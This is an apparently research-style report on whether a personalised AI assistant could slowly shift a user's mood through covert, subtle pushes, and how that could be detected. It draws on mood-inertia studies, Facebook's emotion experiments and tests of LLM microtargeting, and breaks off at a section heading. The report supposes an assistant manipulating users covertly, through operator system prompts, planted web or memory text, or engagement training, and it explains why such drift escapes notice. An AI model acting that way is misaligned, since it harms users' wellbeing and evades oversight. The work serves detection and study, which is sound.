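# Slow, low-intensity emotional manipulation by personalised AI, and how it could be detected

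## What slow emotional manipulation is and how small shifts could add up

Slow emotional manipulation is the gradual shifting of a person's mood through many small influences, none of which would look wrong on its own. For example, a woman might talk every evening for six months to an AI assistant that remembers their earlier conversations. When she mentions a job application, the assistant wishes her luck, but first brings up the number of other applicants. When she describes a quarrel with her sister, it says such things can take years to heal. Each answer is true and polite, but slightly gloomier than it needs to be. The assistant could also err the other way, giving her slightly more comfort about each worry than the facts support. No study has yet tested covert mood manipulation over many months, so for now we have to use arithmetic and similar cases to judge whether some 180 of these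 conversations would change her mood, and whether anyone could tell.

### Mood and manipulation

Psychologists use "affect" as the umbrella term for feeling states, including emotions and moods. Momentary affect is how good or bad (valence) and how activated (arousal) a person reports feeling right now. *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* (Lane, 2026) describes how Beedie and colleagues reviewed more than 100 academic definitions and asked 106 people to write down how they told emotions and moods apart. Both scholars and laypeople distinguished them by duration and cause. An emotion is a short reaction to an identifiable event, such as an athlete's anger at a referee's decision. A mood lasts longer, from hours to weeks in this account, and has no single clear cause, like the irritability that builds up in the same athlete through weeks of fatigue.

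The review *What Intervention Techniques Are Effective in Changing Positive Affective Variables* defines an attitude, as distinct from a mood, as a fairly enduring set of beliefs and preferences about a particular thing. The difference matters because experiments on AI persuasion usually measure attitudes, and a chatbot that can change someone's opinion of a tax may not be able to change their mood. Mood is also a convenient target, partly because a person who feels low for no obvious reason has nothing to trace the feeling back to.

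Manipulation is harder to pin down. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the existing definitions along four criteria:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about minds or moral status.
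- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one reading, the person is worse off than if the system had not acted.

On one account, influence is manipulation when it is covert, persuasion when the person knows about it and assents, and coercion when the person knows about it but does not assent. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuasion offers reasons people can inspect and reject, while manipulation skips that step. A gloomy tone, for example, offers no reasons to inspect. Hiding the aim also seems to make manipulation more effective. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw running disclosures of its tactics and incentives shifted their beliefs 78%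 less towards that objective. However, the study measured beliefs after a single conversation, not moods.

Smith and colleagues and *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) both include emotions among the things a manipulator can steer. Manipulation can be defined here as influence that serves an aim the person has not accepted and that either is hidden from them or bypasses their reasoning. An assistant that calms a user at her request is not manipulating her, but it would be if it used the same words to keep her subscribed and she did not know that was the purpose.

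Harm is a difficult criterion to apply because extra soothing feels pleasant and people's moods change anyway. Any claim of harm therefore needs an estimate of how the person would have felt without the influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that the meaning of "without" is itself contestable for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online, since it could mean a competitor's product or no product at all. It is easier to ask first whether a shift occurred and then argue about its value.

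### Where the push could come from

The operator, meaning the company that runs the assistant, may want this effect and can easily pursue it, since a system prompt (a standing instruction that the user normally never sees) can set the tone of every conversation. Yue and colleagues ran 13 language models through 1,000 scenarios, with another language model playing the user, and scored the conversations for 15 manipulation tactics. When they varied the system prompt of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, its use of these tactics changed strongly in response to both malicious and benign instructions. Each conversation lasted four turns and involved no human user, so the experiment shows how easily an operator can increase or reduce such behaviour, but not how it affects people's moods.

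An outside party, such as an advertiser or a government, could also steer the assistant by planting text in the web pages it reads or in the memory it keeps about the user. The operator would then be a victim too, and would have its own reasons to look for the manipulation.

The third possibility is that nobody intends the manipulation. Suppose a company trains its assistant to maximise how often people come back, and slightly sad or dependent people come back more. Training will then tend to strengthen outputs that make users sadder or more dependent. Carroll and colleagues note that a system cannot make anyone addicted in one step, but that a capable system optimising over many steps could move a person gradually. Training on short-term measures may not prevent this, because companies keep retraining and retuning their systems, which can favour the versions that earn the most in the long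 run. As partial evidence, Carroll and colleagues cite social media companies that had to deliberately push angry posts and clickbait down the rankings, though they grant that supply and demand explains some of that content. Training chatbots on their users' approval raises a similar worry.

An investigator may find a written instruction if an operator set up the manipulation, or planted text if an outsider did. Training for engagement leaves neither, so the investigator may have only the effect on users as evidence.

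### The arithmetic of small pushes

Researchers usually express the size of such an effect in standard deviations (SD). They compare the average of the people who received the influence with the average of those who did not, and divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. Suppose people rate their mood on a slider from 0 to 100 and the ratings have an SD of 20. A shift of 0.01 SD is then 0.2 points, a smaller change than anyone can make on the slider. A shift of 0.10 SD is two points and moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. A shift of 0.5 SD, which psychologists conventionally call a medium-sized effect, moves the same person to about the 69th percentile.

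Now let each day's conversation push the user's mood by an amount p, and let a share c of yesterday's shift survive into today. After one day the shift is p. After two days it is p + cp, after three it is p + cp + c²p, and after n days the sum comes to

p(1 − cⁿ) / (1 − c)

If c is below 1, the term cⁿ dwindles and the shift levels off at p/(1 − c). If nothing fades, c equals 1 and the total is simply n times p. For a daily push of 0.01 SD, the results look like this:

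| Share carried over (c) | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.02 SD |
| 0.9 | 0.05 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 0.99 | 0.07 SD | 0.26 SD | 0.60 SD | 1.00 SD |
| 1 (nothing fades) | 0.07 SD | 0.30 SD | 0.90 SD | none |

If half of each shift persists, the user's total shift reaches 0.02 SD within a week and stays there, however many conversations follow. Even if 90% persists, the total levels off at only 0.10 SD. It becomes large only if almost none of each shift fades.

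The formula also assumes that p stays fixed, which overstates the effect because people get used to things. If habituation makes each day's push 5% weaker than the last, the total levels off at 0.20 SD even if none of the earlier effect fades. The feasibility of slow manipulation therefore depends on carry-over and habituation, both of which have to be measured.

### What the evidence suggests about carry-over and habituation

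Psychologists have argued about whether small effects add up since 1985, when Robert Abelson calculated that a baseball player's batting skill explains only about 0.3% of the variation in the result of a single turn at bat, though it matters a great deal over many turns. Funder and Ozer similarly argued in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019) that a correlation of 0.05 is very small for single events but may be consequential "in the not-very-long run".

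Baseball is an unusually favourable case for accumulation, however, because hits go into a tally and never fade (the bottom row of the table). Berggren and Flake (2026) identify another reason in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*. Averaging over many occasions removes random noise, and in Abelson's example this leaves only the predictor's effect, because the predictor (a player's true batting average) is the same thing as the long-run outcome. Mood has many other stable causes, such as health, income and temperament. Suppose an assistant's steady influence accounts for 0.3% of the variation in mood on a given day, and other lasting differences between people account for 40%. Averaging away all the daily noise then raises the assistant's share to about 0.7%, where Abelson's logic would give 100%. Berggren and Flake also show that a long-term effect can be smaller than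 the short-term one, even without habituation.

In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues list forces that work against accumulation: habituation, people's own counteracting responses, and homeostasis, the tendency to return to a set point. They ask anyone who claims that an effect accumulates to explain why these forces would not cancel it, and ideally to test the claim. Such tests do not always find accumulation. In a meta-analysis of aggressive game play and youth aggression, *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, longer study periods were associated with smaller effects, although an earlier meta-analysis had found some sign of the opposite.

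Researchers have directly measured carry-over in mood itself. Statisticians call it inertia and estimate it by checking how well a person's last rating predicts the next. *What happens at night?* (Lücke, Scott and colleagues, 2025) analysed the ratings of 254 people in the Bronx, who reported their feelings five times a day for up to 42 days. Over an average gap of 2.6 hours, the carry-over was 0.28 for negative affect and 0.36 for positive affect. From the last rating of one day to the first of the next, it was about 0.19 for both. That is low, but if feelings had kept fading overnight at their daytime rate, there would have been almost no carry-over by morning.

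Ratings of whole days resemble each other more. In the diary study *Daily emotional inertia and long-term subjective well-being among people living with HIV*, the carry-over from one day to the next was 0.45 for negative emotions and 0.38 for positive ones. Some of that resemblance must come from causes still present the next day, such as an illness, so it may overstate how much of a single push survives. Stawski, Cichy and colleagues (2022) come closer to isolating one push in *Daily Stress Processes as Potential Intervention Targets to Reduce Gender Differences*. They interviewed 1,289 American adults by telephone over eight days and had them rate their negative feelings from 0 to 4. A stressor such as an argument was associated with a rise of 0.12 on the same day and only 0.01 the next day, a carry-over of roughly 8%.

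For a daily push of 0.01 SD, the formula gives plateaus between 0.011 and 0.018 SD as the carry-over ranges from 0.08 to 0.45. With these numbers, the six months of gloomy evenings would leave the user's mood barely lower than the first week did.

Lücke and colleagues' carry-over figure would not show a slow drift in a person's baseline, because they let each baseline differ from day to day and between study periods, which was sensible for their purpose. The averages also hide large differences between people. Carry-over within the day was stronger in those who reported more stress, and negative feelings lingered more at moments when people were caught up in repetitive worries. It is also unknown whether a diffuse push with no visible cause fades as quickly as the effect of an argument, which a person can identify and get over.

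*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) offers a theory that suggests both how users might get used to emotional manipulation and how its effects might build up. It reviews experiments, one of them with 18,420 smartphone users, in which happiness depended on whether rewards were better than expected, not on how large they were. If mood works this way in general, users would soon come to expect a constantly gloomy assistant, and it would lose its effect. But under the theory, a low mood also makes later outcomes seem worse than they are, which causes more disappointment and lowers mood further until expectations catch up. In one of the experiments, winning or losing $7 in a single draw changed the mood and later choices of participants who described themselves as emotionally unstable. Slow manipulation might likewise have no effect on most users and a considerable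 effect on a few. A personalised assistant could also change its approach as users got used to it, unlike a fixed laboratory stimulus.

Perhaps the closest human analogue is living with a roommate who has depressive symptoms. *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes* (Quinn, Canevello and Crocker, 2023) followed 245 pairs of American students who had not known each other before they moved in together. Over the academic year, depressive symptoms spread between roommates who felt close. This is an example of emotional contagion, in which people pick up a feeling from someone who expresses it. Earlier roommate studies had conflicting results, and one large study found contagion of anxiety over a year but not of depression or happiness. Close roommates also share much else that could affect both their moods. Still, the result gives some reason to think that months of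 daily contact can affect how people feel, and that this effect may depend on closeness.

### Why such a shift would be hard to see

Each message is innocuous. Someone who read all 180 of the woman's conversations would find remarks that a tactful friend might make. Smith and colleagues observe that users may mistake steering for personalised or helpful advice, and Carroll and colleagues warn that subtle behaviour over long periods might go undetected unless someone monitors for it specifically.

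Each person's mood also varies for many other reasons. Participants in the study by Stawski and colleagues reported stressors on 38% of days, and their negative feelings on those days were about double the usual level. That increase is roughly half an SD, about fifty times the daily push in the example. No one could notice the push in their own week, and researchers can detect it only by averaging over very many people.

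Finally, users of a personalised system have no common version to compare, as readers of a newspaper do. Each user has a different history with the assistant and asks it different things, so a difference in tone between two users' conversations is not proof of manipulation. The company may also struggle to spot a problem. Carroll and colleagues, drawing on legal work about personalised advertising, note that firms can generate so many different experiences that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later.

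## Facebook's experiments on users' mood in 2012 and 2020

Facebook has taken part in two experiments large enough to detect shifts of a few hundredths of a standard deviation. For a week in January 2012, it withheld some of the positive or negative posts from people's feeds. In autumn 2020, a team of academics and company researchers paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for up to six weeks. The 2012 experiment was covert, like the manipulation this report considers, but it measured what people wrote, not how they felt. The 2020 experiment asked people how they felt, but they knew they had left the platform, and the experiment did not alter the emotional tone of the content they were missing.

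### Withholding emotional posts

Facebook's News Feed shows people their friends' posts when they open the site. Friends write more than anyone can read, so a ranking program chooses which posts to show. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) used this program to test whether feelings spread through text alone.

A word-counting program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) sorted the posts. It labelled a post positive if it contained any word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained any from a list of negative words. By this rule, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative. Each time users loaded the feed, Facebook withheld some positive posts from one randomly chosen group and some negative posts from another. Each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of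 being withheld, depending on the user. A withheld post could still appear the next time the user loaded the feed, and it stayed on the friend's own page. Private messages were unaffected.

Seeing fewer posts might itself change what people write, so each experimental group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. A user who missed 10% of positive posts lost 4.68% of the whole feed, so the matching control user also lost 4.68%. The equivalent for negative posts was 2.24%. Kramer and colleagues call the manipulation "minimal", but for users with the highest omission rate, it withheld about 42% of the posts in each viewing when it targeted positive posts and about 20% when it targeted negative ones.

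The outcome was the percentage of positive and of negative words in each person's own status updates during the week. Of the 689,003 people in the experiment, about 155,000 in each of the four groups posted at least once. Together they wrote more than 122 million words. The groups had not differed in the week before. Kramer and colleagues gave more weight to people who had more posts withheld, and found these differences from the control groups:

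| Posts withheld | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points (0.02 SD) | +0.04 percentage points (printed as 0.001 SD, probably 0.01) |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points (0.008 SD) | −0.07 percentage points (0.02 SD) |

The figure of 0.001 SD is probably a misprint, because the paper's test statistic implies about 0.01. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.003 for the rise in positive words, but the test statistic implies about 0.03. The evidence that withholding positive or negative posts led people to use more words of the opposite kind is therefore weaker than the evidence that it led them to use fewer words of the same kind.

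The average participant wrote roughly 200 words that week, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points means about one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues argue that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, where even an effect of 0.001 SD would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That is a fair point about the total, but it's little help in judging the effect on any one person, because the same average could come from a tiny change in everyone or a larger one in a few people.

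People also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall when the filter withheld positive posts, and 0.3% fewer when it withheld negative ones. A company that tuned its feed to keep people posting would therefore have had a reason to keep positive posts in it. These figures don't settle whether training for engagement would favour sadder users, since someone who posts less may still visit just as often.

### Did people feel different, or only write differently?

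Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions influence our own moods, but they did not ask participants about their moods. The psychologist John Grohol made this objection in BuzzFeed News' *Academics Question the Value of Facebook's Controversial Research*. The researchers defended their method by saying that LIWC scores correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being.

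One rival explanation is priming, in which reading a word makes a person more likely to use it. Language Jones, a linguistics blog, raised this in *Facebook's "Emotional Contagion" Study Design* and also noted that LIWC would score enthusiastic slang such as "nasty" as negative. Kramer and colleagues have a partial answer to the priming objection, since people who saw fewer positive posts also used more negative words, which simple copying would not produce. The blog also objected that friends may write alike because they went through the same event. This objection is weaker against a randomised experiment, because shared events affect the experimental and control groups equally.

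Tone matching is harder to rule out. A columnist in MPR News' *Why Facebook's emotion study got it wrong* (2014) suggested that people adjust their tone to match their peers' to avoid standing out. Someone whose feed has turned sombre might not post her holiday photos and might feel freer to mention a bad day, without feeling any worse. Tone matching would produce all four effects in the table. People do seem to consider their audience. In *Once More with Feeling*, an analysis of millions of Facebook posts, users with larger and more diverse networks shared fewer emotions.

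Direct tests also suggest that counting emotion words is a poor way to measure how people feel. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) drew on four studies in which young adults reported their feelings several times a day. The emotion words in participants' Facebook posts neither predicted these reports nor were predicted by them. Much larger samples may not help. In simulations with increasing numbers of observations, significant relationships appeared, but in three of six models they ran in the wrong direction. When human judges rated how emotional the same posts were, though, their ratings did predict how the writers felt, so the posts evidently contained information about feelings that the word counts missed.

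*Emotion in Social Media* (Panger, 2017) found much the same with 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users. Participants' own ratings of the emotions in their posts had a low to moderate correlation with their feelings over a week, but LIWC's ratings had no association with those feelings. Among the Facebook users, the association was also weaker for people who paid more attention to privacy and self-presentation. Speech may be no better a guide to mood than writing. A study described by the British Psychological Society found no association between the number of emotion words in 1,579 samples of everyday talk and the speakers' reported moods.

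In a randomised experiment, a noisy measure can hide a real effect but doesn't create one, so withholding posts did change what people wrote. But the 0.02 SD change in word use doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the change in mood. If word use correlates with mood at only 0.1, and the filter affected words solely by changing mood, then mood must have shifted by 0.2 SD. That is hard to believe, because it is more than three times the effect of leaving Facebook altogether in the 2020 experiment. If people were only matching the tone of what they read, their mood didn't change at all. Panger's results suggest the change was near the low end, because the emotions that were over-represented in posts did not tend to show up in how people felt while browsing. His participants mostly felt calmer, with a slight tilt towards negative emotion.

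### The dispute over consent

Facebook did not ask the 689,003 people whether they wanted to take part. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. The paper caused an outcry when it appeared in June 2014. The sociologist Matthew Salganik recounts in *Emotional Contagion*, a section of *Bit by Bit*, that critics objected mainly that participants had consented to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The review board at Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes.

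The journal responded the following month with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), which noted that US federal policy on human research treats informed consent and the chance to opt out as best practice in most cases. Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow that policy. The editors stood by their decision to publish but were concerned that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with those principles. They did not retract the paper or question its findings.

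Salganik reports a worry that companies learned from the criticism to keep quiet about such experiments, not to stop running them. The criticism may also have helped bring about an ethical review process for research at Facebook. People who know their feed is being manipulated may watch for it, which could weaken the effect under study, but researchers can hardly obtain informed consent without telling them.

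### Two studies that left feeds alone

Researchers can avoid this problem if something other than an experimenter changes what people see. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used rain for this purpose. If it rains in Chicago and people in dry Phoenix with friends in Chicago write gloomier posts that day, the mood has presumably spread through those friendships. The team, which included Kramer, analysed 1,180 days of posts from the 100 most populous US cities. A rainy day reduced the number of positive posts by 1.19% and increased the number of negative ones by 1.16%. The team then used only the changes caused by rain to predict what friends wrote in dry cities.

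Each additional negative post led to 1.29 more negative posts among the writer's friends, and each additional positive post led to 1.75 more positive ones. These figures are totals across all of a person's friends, which makes them look much larger than the 2012 results. For someone with 200 friends, 1.29 extra posts is about one for every 155 friends.

The method assumes that distant rain affects people only through what their friends express. Coviello and colleagues checked that future weather did not appear to affect today's posts, and that the results held up when they allowed for posts about the weather. Neither check would detect whether the effect could have spread outside Facebook, such as through a cancelled visit or a grumpy phone call. They also measured emotion with LIWC, so the problem of inferring feelings from words remains. Because they looked at same-day effects, their results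 cannot show whether the effects build up over time.

Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, used observational data, without an instrument such as rainfall. They randomly sampled 3,800 Twitter users and reconstructed what the accounts each user followed had posted in the hour before each of that user's tweets. For comparison, they pooled all of these earlier tweets and reassigned them at random. Before a user posted something negative, 21.6% of the preceding tweets were negative, against 17.3% in the reshuffled data, a gap of 4.34 percentage points. Before a positive post, 38.9% were positive, against 34.4%, a gap of 4.50 points.

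Ferrara and Yang assume that people read every tweet available to them in that hour, which they concede is idealised. A more serious problem is homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect. Reshuffling breaks the link between users and the accounts they chose to follow, so the gap includes any similarity that already existed between them. Ferrara and Yang acknowledge this too, citing a theoretical argument that data like theirs cannot separate contagion from homophily. The same problem affects their finding that a fifth of users were highly susceptible, with more than half of their tweets matching the tone they had just been exposed to. A cheerful person who follows other cheerful people would get a high score even if those people's tweets had no effect on them.

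### Paying people to leave

The 2020 experiment avoided both problems by assigning people at random and asking them how they felt. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform for *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. The study was part of a partnership between academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Critics later disputed other results from the same partnership.

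The study offered a random 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the US presidential election. It offered the other 73% $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Everyone therefore deactivated and thought of themselves as part of a study about it, which reduced the risk that one group would report feeling better because they expected to. The study compared five further weeks of deactivation with five weeks of normal use.

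In a survey that opened the day after the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". Allcott and colleagues averaged the three answers into an index, reversing the scores for depression and anxiety so that a higher number meant a better mood. Because some people in the six-week group still logged in, the researchers scaled the results to estimate the effect of staying away completely.

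Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.09. Happiness rose by 0.064 SD, depression improved by 0.039 and anxiety by 0.028, though the change in anxiety could be due to chance. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041 SD. That result was significant on its own (p = 0.016), but not after correcting for the 61 outcomes in the wider study, most of them political.

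An improvement of 0.060 SD moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions, such as courses of mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average. The election also seems to have worsened people's mood, since the comparison group's mood was 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the vote than before it or in December.

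In exploratory analyses, the benefit of leaving Facebook came mainly from people aged 35 and over, while the benefit of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD. Heavier users did not benefit significantly more than lighter ones. This is slightly surprising if the effect depends on time spent on the platform, because heavier users gave up more of it.

Less than 1% of the people who saw an invitation completed the experiment, and those who did were more liberal and more politically engaged than typical users, although weighting corrected for some of this. The group that left Facebook for six weeks started out in a worse mood than its comparison group, which the analysis took into account. A more important limit for the question of mood manipulation is that people who left mostly moved to other apps. Time on Facebook fell by 37 minutes a day, but total app use fell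 by only 9. Instagram users spent 20 fewer minutes a day there and spent essentially all of that time on other apps. The results therefore mostly show how Facebook and Instagram compare with whatever people use instead.

Seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for one to four weeks found an average improvement of 0.11 SD. One was a 2018 trial for which Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues recruited 1,661 Facebook users (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2025, *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*). The smallest effect, 0.02 SD, and the largest, 0.47 SD, both came from one-week studies with about 150 people or fewer. Because small studies often exaggerate effects, these results don't show that the benefit shrinks with time, but there is no sign that it grows.

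According to Carrier Management (2025), court filings describe a 2020 project called "Mercury", in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. According to internal documents, these people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Meta replies, in The American Bazaar, that it ended the project because the method was flawed and that the results were inconclusive. Without effect sizes, the project adds little to the scientific evidence, but it suggests that a company can have relevant data about its users' mood for years before outsiders hear of it.

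Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as a non-experimental study would, by comparing lighter with heavier users and by following the same people over time. These estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. This may be the most useful finding for anyone hoping to detect manipulation from observation alone.

### Does the effect of leaving cap the effect of a subtle change?

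If giving up Facebook entirely for five weeks changes mood by only 0.06 SD, making Facebook slightly gloomier should probably change it by less. The users whose phones the researchers tracked would otherwise have spent about 51 minutes a day on the app, more than many people spend talking to an assistant. On this view, a slightly gloomy chatbot should change mood by well below 0.06 SD.

The earlier formula for accumulation allows a rough comparison between Facebook and the woman's assistant. If between 8% and 45% of a mood shift survives to the next day, a lasting difference of 0.06 SD requires a daily push of about 0.03 to 0.06 SD. The assistant's assumed push of 0.01 SD a day would then be between a fifth and a third of Facebook's net daily effect, which is a large effect to assume for a few gloomy remarks.

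The argument for a cap is incomplete, however, because leaving Facebook removes both the content that raises people's mood and the content that lowers it. If the good content raised a user's mood by 0.20 SD and the bad content lowered it by 0.26 SD, leaving would improve her mood by 0.06 SD, as in the experiment. But a feed that dropped half of the good content and kept all of the bad would lower her mood by a further 0.10 SD. These figures are invented, and the experiment is equally compatible with 0.01 and 0.07. It measured only the net effect, whereas someone who controls the feed can change the good and bad content separately.

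The 2012 results illustrate, on a small scale, how a one-sided filter might affect what users write more than a balanced one. Withholding positive posts cut the share of positive words in users' own posts by 0.10 percentage points, while withholding negative posts raised it by 0.06. If the effects simply add up, withholding both kinds would have cut it by only 0.04 points. Nobody tested that combination, and the experiment measured users' words, not their feelings.

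The move to other apps weakens the cap further. A person who swaps Facebook for another social network may exchange one mixture for a similar one, and Allcott and Gentzkow think blocking a wider set of apps could have had larger effects. The average may also hide opposite effects, with Facebook cheering some people up and making others miserable. A personalised system could learn what kind of content each user responds to and push them accordingly, whereas leaving Facebook is the same intervention for everyone.

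Five weeks might also be too short to show the full effect. If 99% of each day's shift in mood carried over to the next, the four weeks covered by the survey would have shown only about a fifth of the eventual effect, which would then be around 0.3 SD. The diary studies make such a high carry-over unlikely for ordinary moods, though they did not test a steady push in one direction.

So the 0.06 SD is not a strict upper limit, but it is still a reason for scepticism, because there is no direct evidence that the opposing forces within Facebook are large. The one experiment that pushed in a single direction withheld up to two-fifths of the posts some people would have seen in a viewing, and changed their use of emotional words by 0.02 SD. An assistant trying to stay inconspicuous could hardly be so heavy-handed, although it speaks to the user directly, unlike a feed of friends' posts. The missing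 experiment would tilt content in one direction for months, with regular surveys of people's mood. Researchers could run a version on social media without the company's help, by using a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of consenting users.

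## Tests of messages tailored to the individual

Facebook's 2012 experiment applied the same kind of filter to everyone in a group. An assistant with data about its user could instead choose what to say to that person, and people often assume that this would make it far more influential. Researchers have mostly tested this assumption on adverts and political messages, in studies of microtargeting, which means choosing or writing a message to fit data about its recipient. They measured clicks, purchases and opinions, not moods, but their experiments show how much a few personal facts add to a message that might have worked without them.

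### Adverts matched to personality

The best-known early evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), in which Sandra Matz and three colleagues described Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the team selected people who had liked pages that tend to appeal to people with a particular trait, such as extraversion. Adverts that matched people's extraversion or openness to new experience produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. These increases were relative to low rates. The campaign for a beauty retailer reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases.

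Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned people to adverts at random. Matz's team chose each audience, but Facebook's delivery system decided who within it saw which advert, and that system favours people who are predicted to respond. If the matched adverts happened to reach keener shoppers, they would sell more even if matching made no difference. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) warns of the same problem in platforms' own split tests, which still show different adverts to different kinds of user, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the advert from that of the targeting.

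Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning messages to participants in online surveys. Language models have made it cheap to write a separate message for each participant. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven small studies, with 1,788 participants in total, in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than untailored ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reported a similar advantage for political adverts tailored to personality.

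Telling people that a message is tailored to them may not help them much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, added pop-up warnings to tailored adverts in three studies, and the tailored versions were still more persuasive. The running disclosures that Smith and colleagues tested worked much better, perhaps because they gave people more information than a notice that an advert is tailored.

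### What personal data adds to a language model's message

Larger experiments have found much less benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words in favour of one of four policy positions. Each of the 8,587 American participants read a message tailored to facts about them, a message tailored to false details, a generic message or no message. GPT-4 received between one and nine details per person, such as age, occupation, religion and party, with instructions to use them without mentioning them so that readers would not notice the tailoring.

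The tailored messages moved support for the policy by 4.83 percentage points compared with reading nothing, and the generic ones moved it by 6.20. Chance could explain that difference, but there was no sign that tailoring helped on average. On two of the four issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones. Giving GPT-4 more facts made no detectable difference either.

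Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find the opposite. They assigned 900 people to short online debates against another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opposing side were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a human without them. When the two differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time.

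The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. That range includes both a slight decrease and more than a doubling, so the study doesn't settle whether the personal data helped. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its texts scored much the same on measures such as tone and analytical style with or without the facts, though it may still have chosen different arguments.

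Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in a generic message, a message tailored to about a dozen background facts, or a six-turn conversation. Most versions shifted opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring gave no detectable advantage. The experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. When the researchers compared the texts, they found that tailoring had changed the wording but left the main arguments largely the same.

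*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest test. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants, counting repeat participants each time, and used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 British political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the simplest form of personalisation, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it. In other forms, they trained models on such data and nine further facts, including age, party and trust in AI. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of about 8.5 points, and no single method added more than one point.

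| Study | What the model knew | Format | Tailored compared with untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine background facts | One message | 1.4 points lower, could be chance |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six background facts | Ten-minute debate | Odds 48.7% higher, could be chance |
| Argyle and colleagues | A dozen or so background facts | One message | No detectable difference |
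| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | Conversation | 0.43 points higher |

### Why the results seem to conflict

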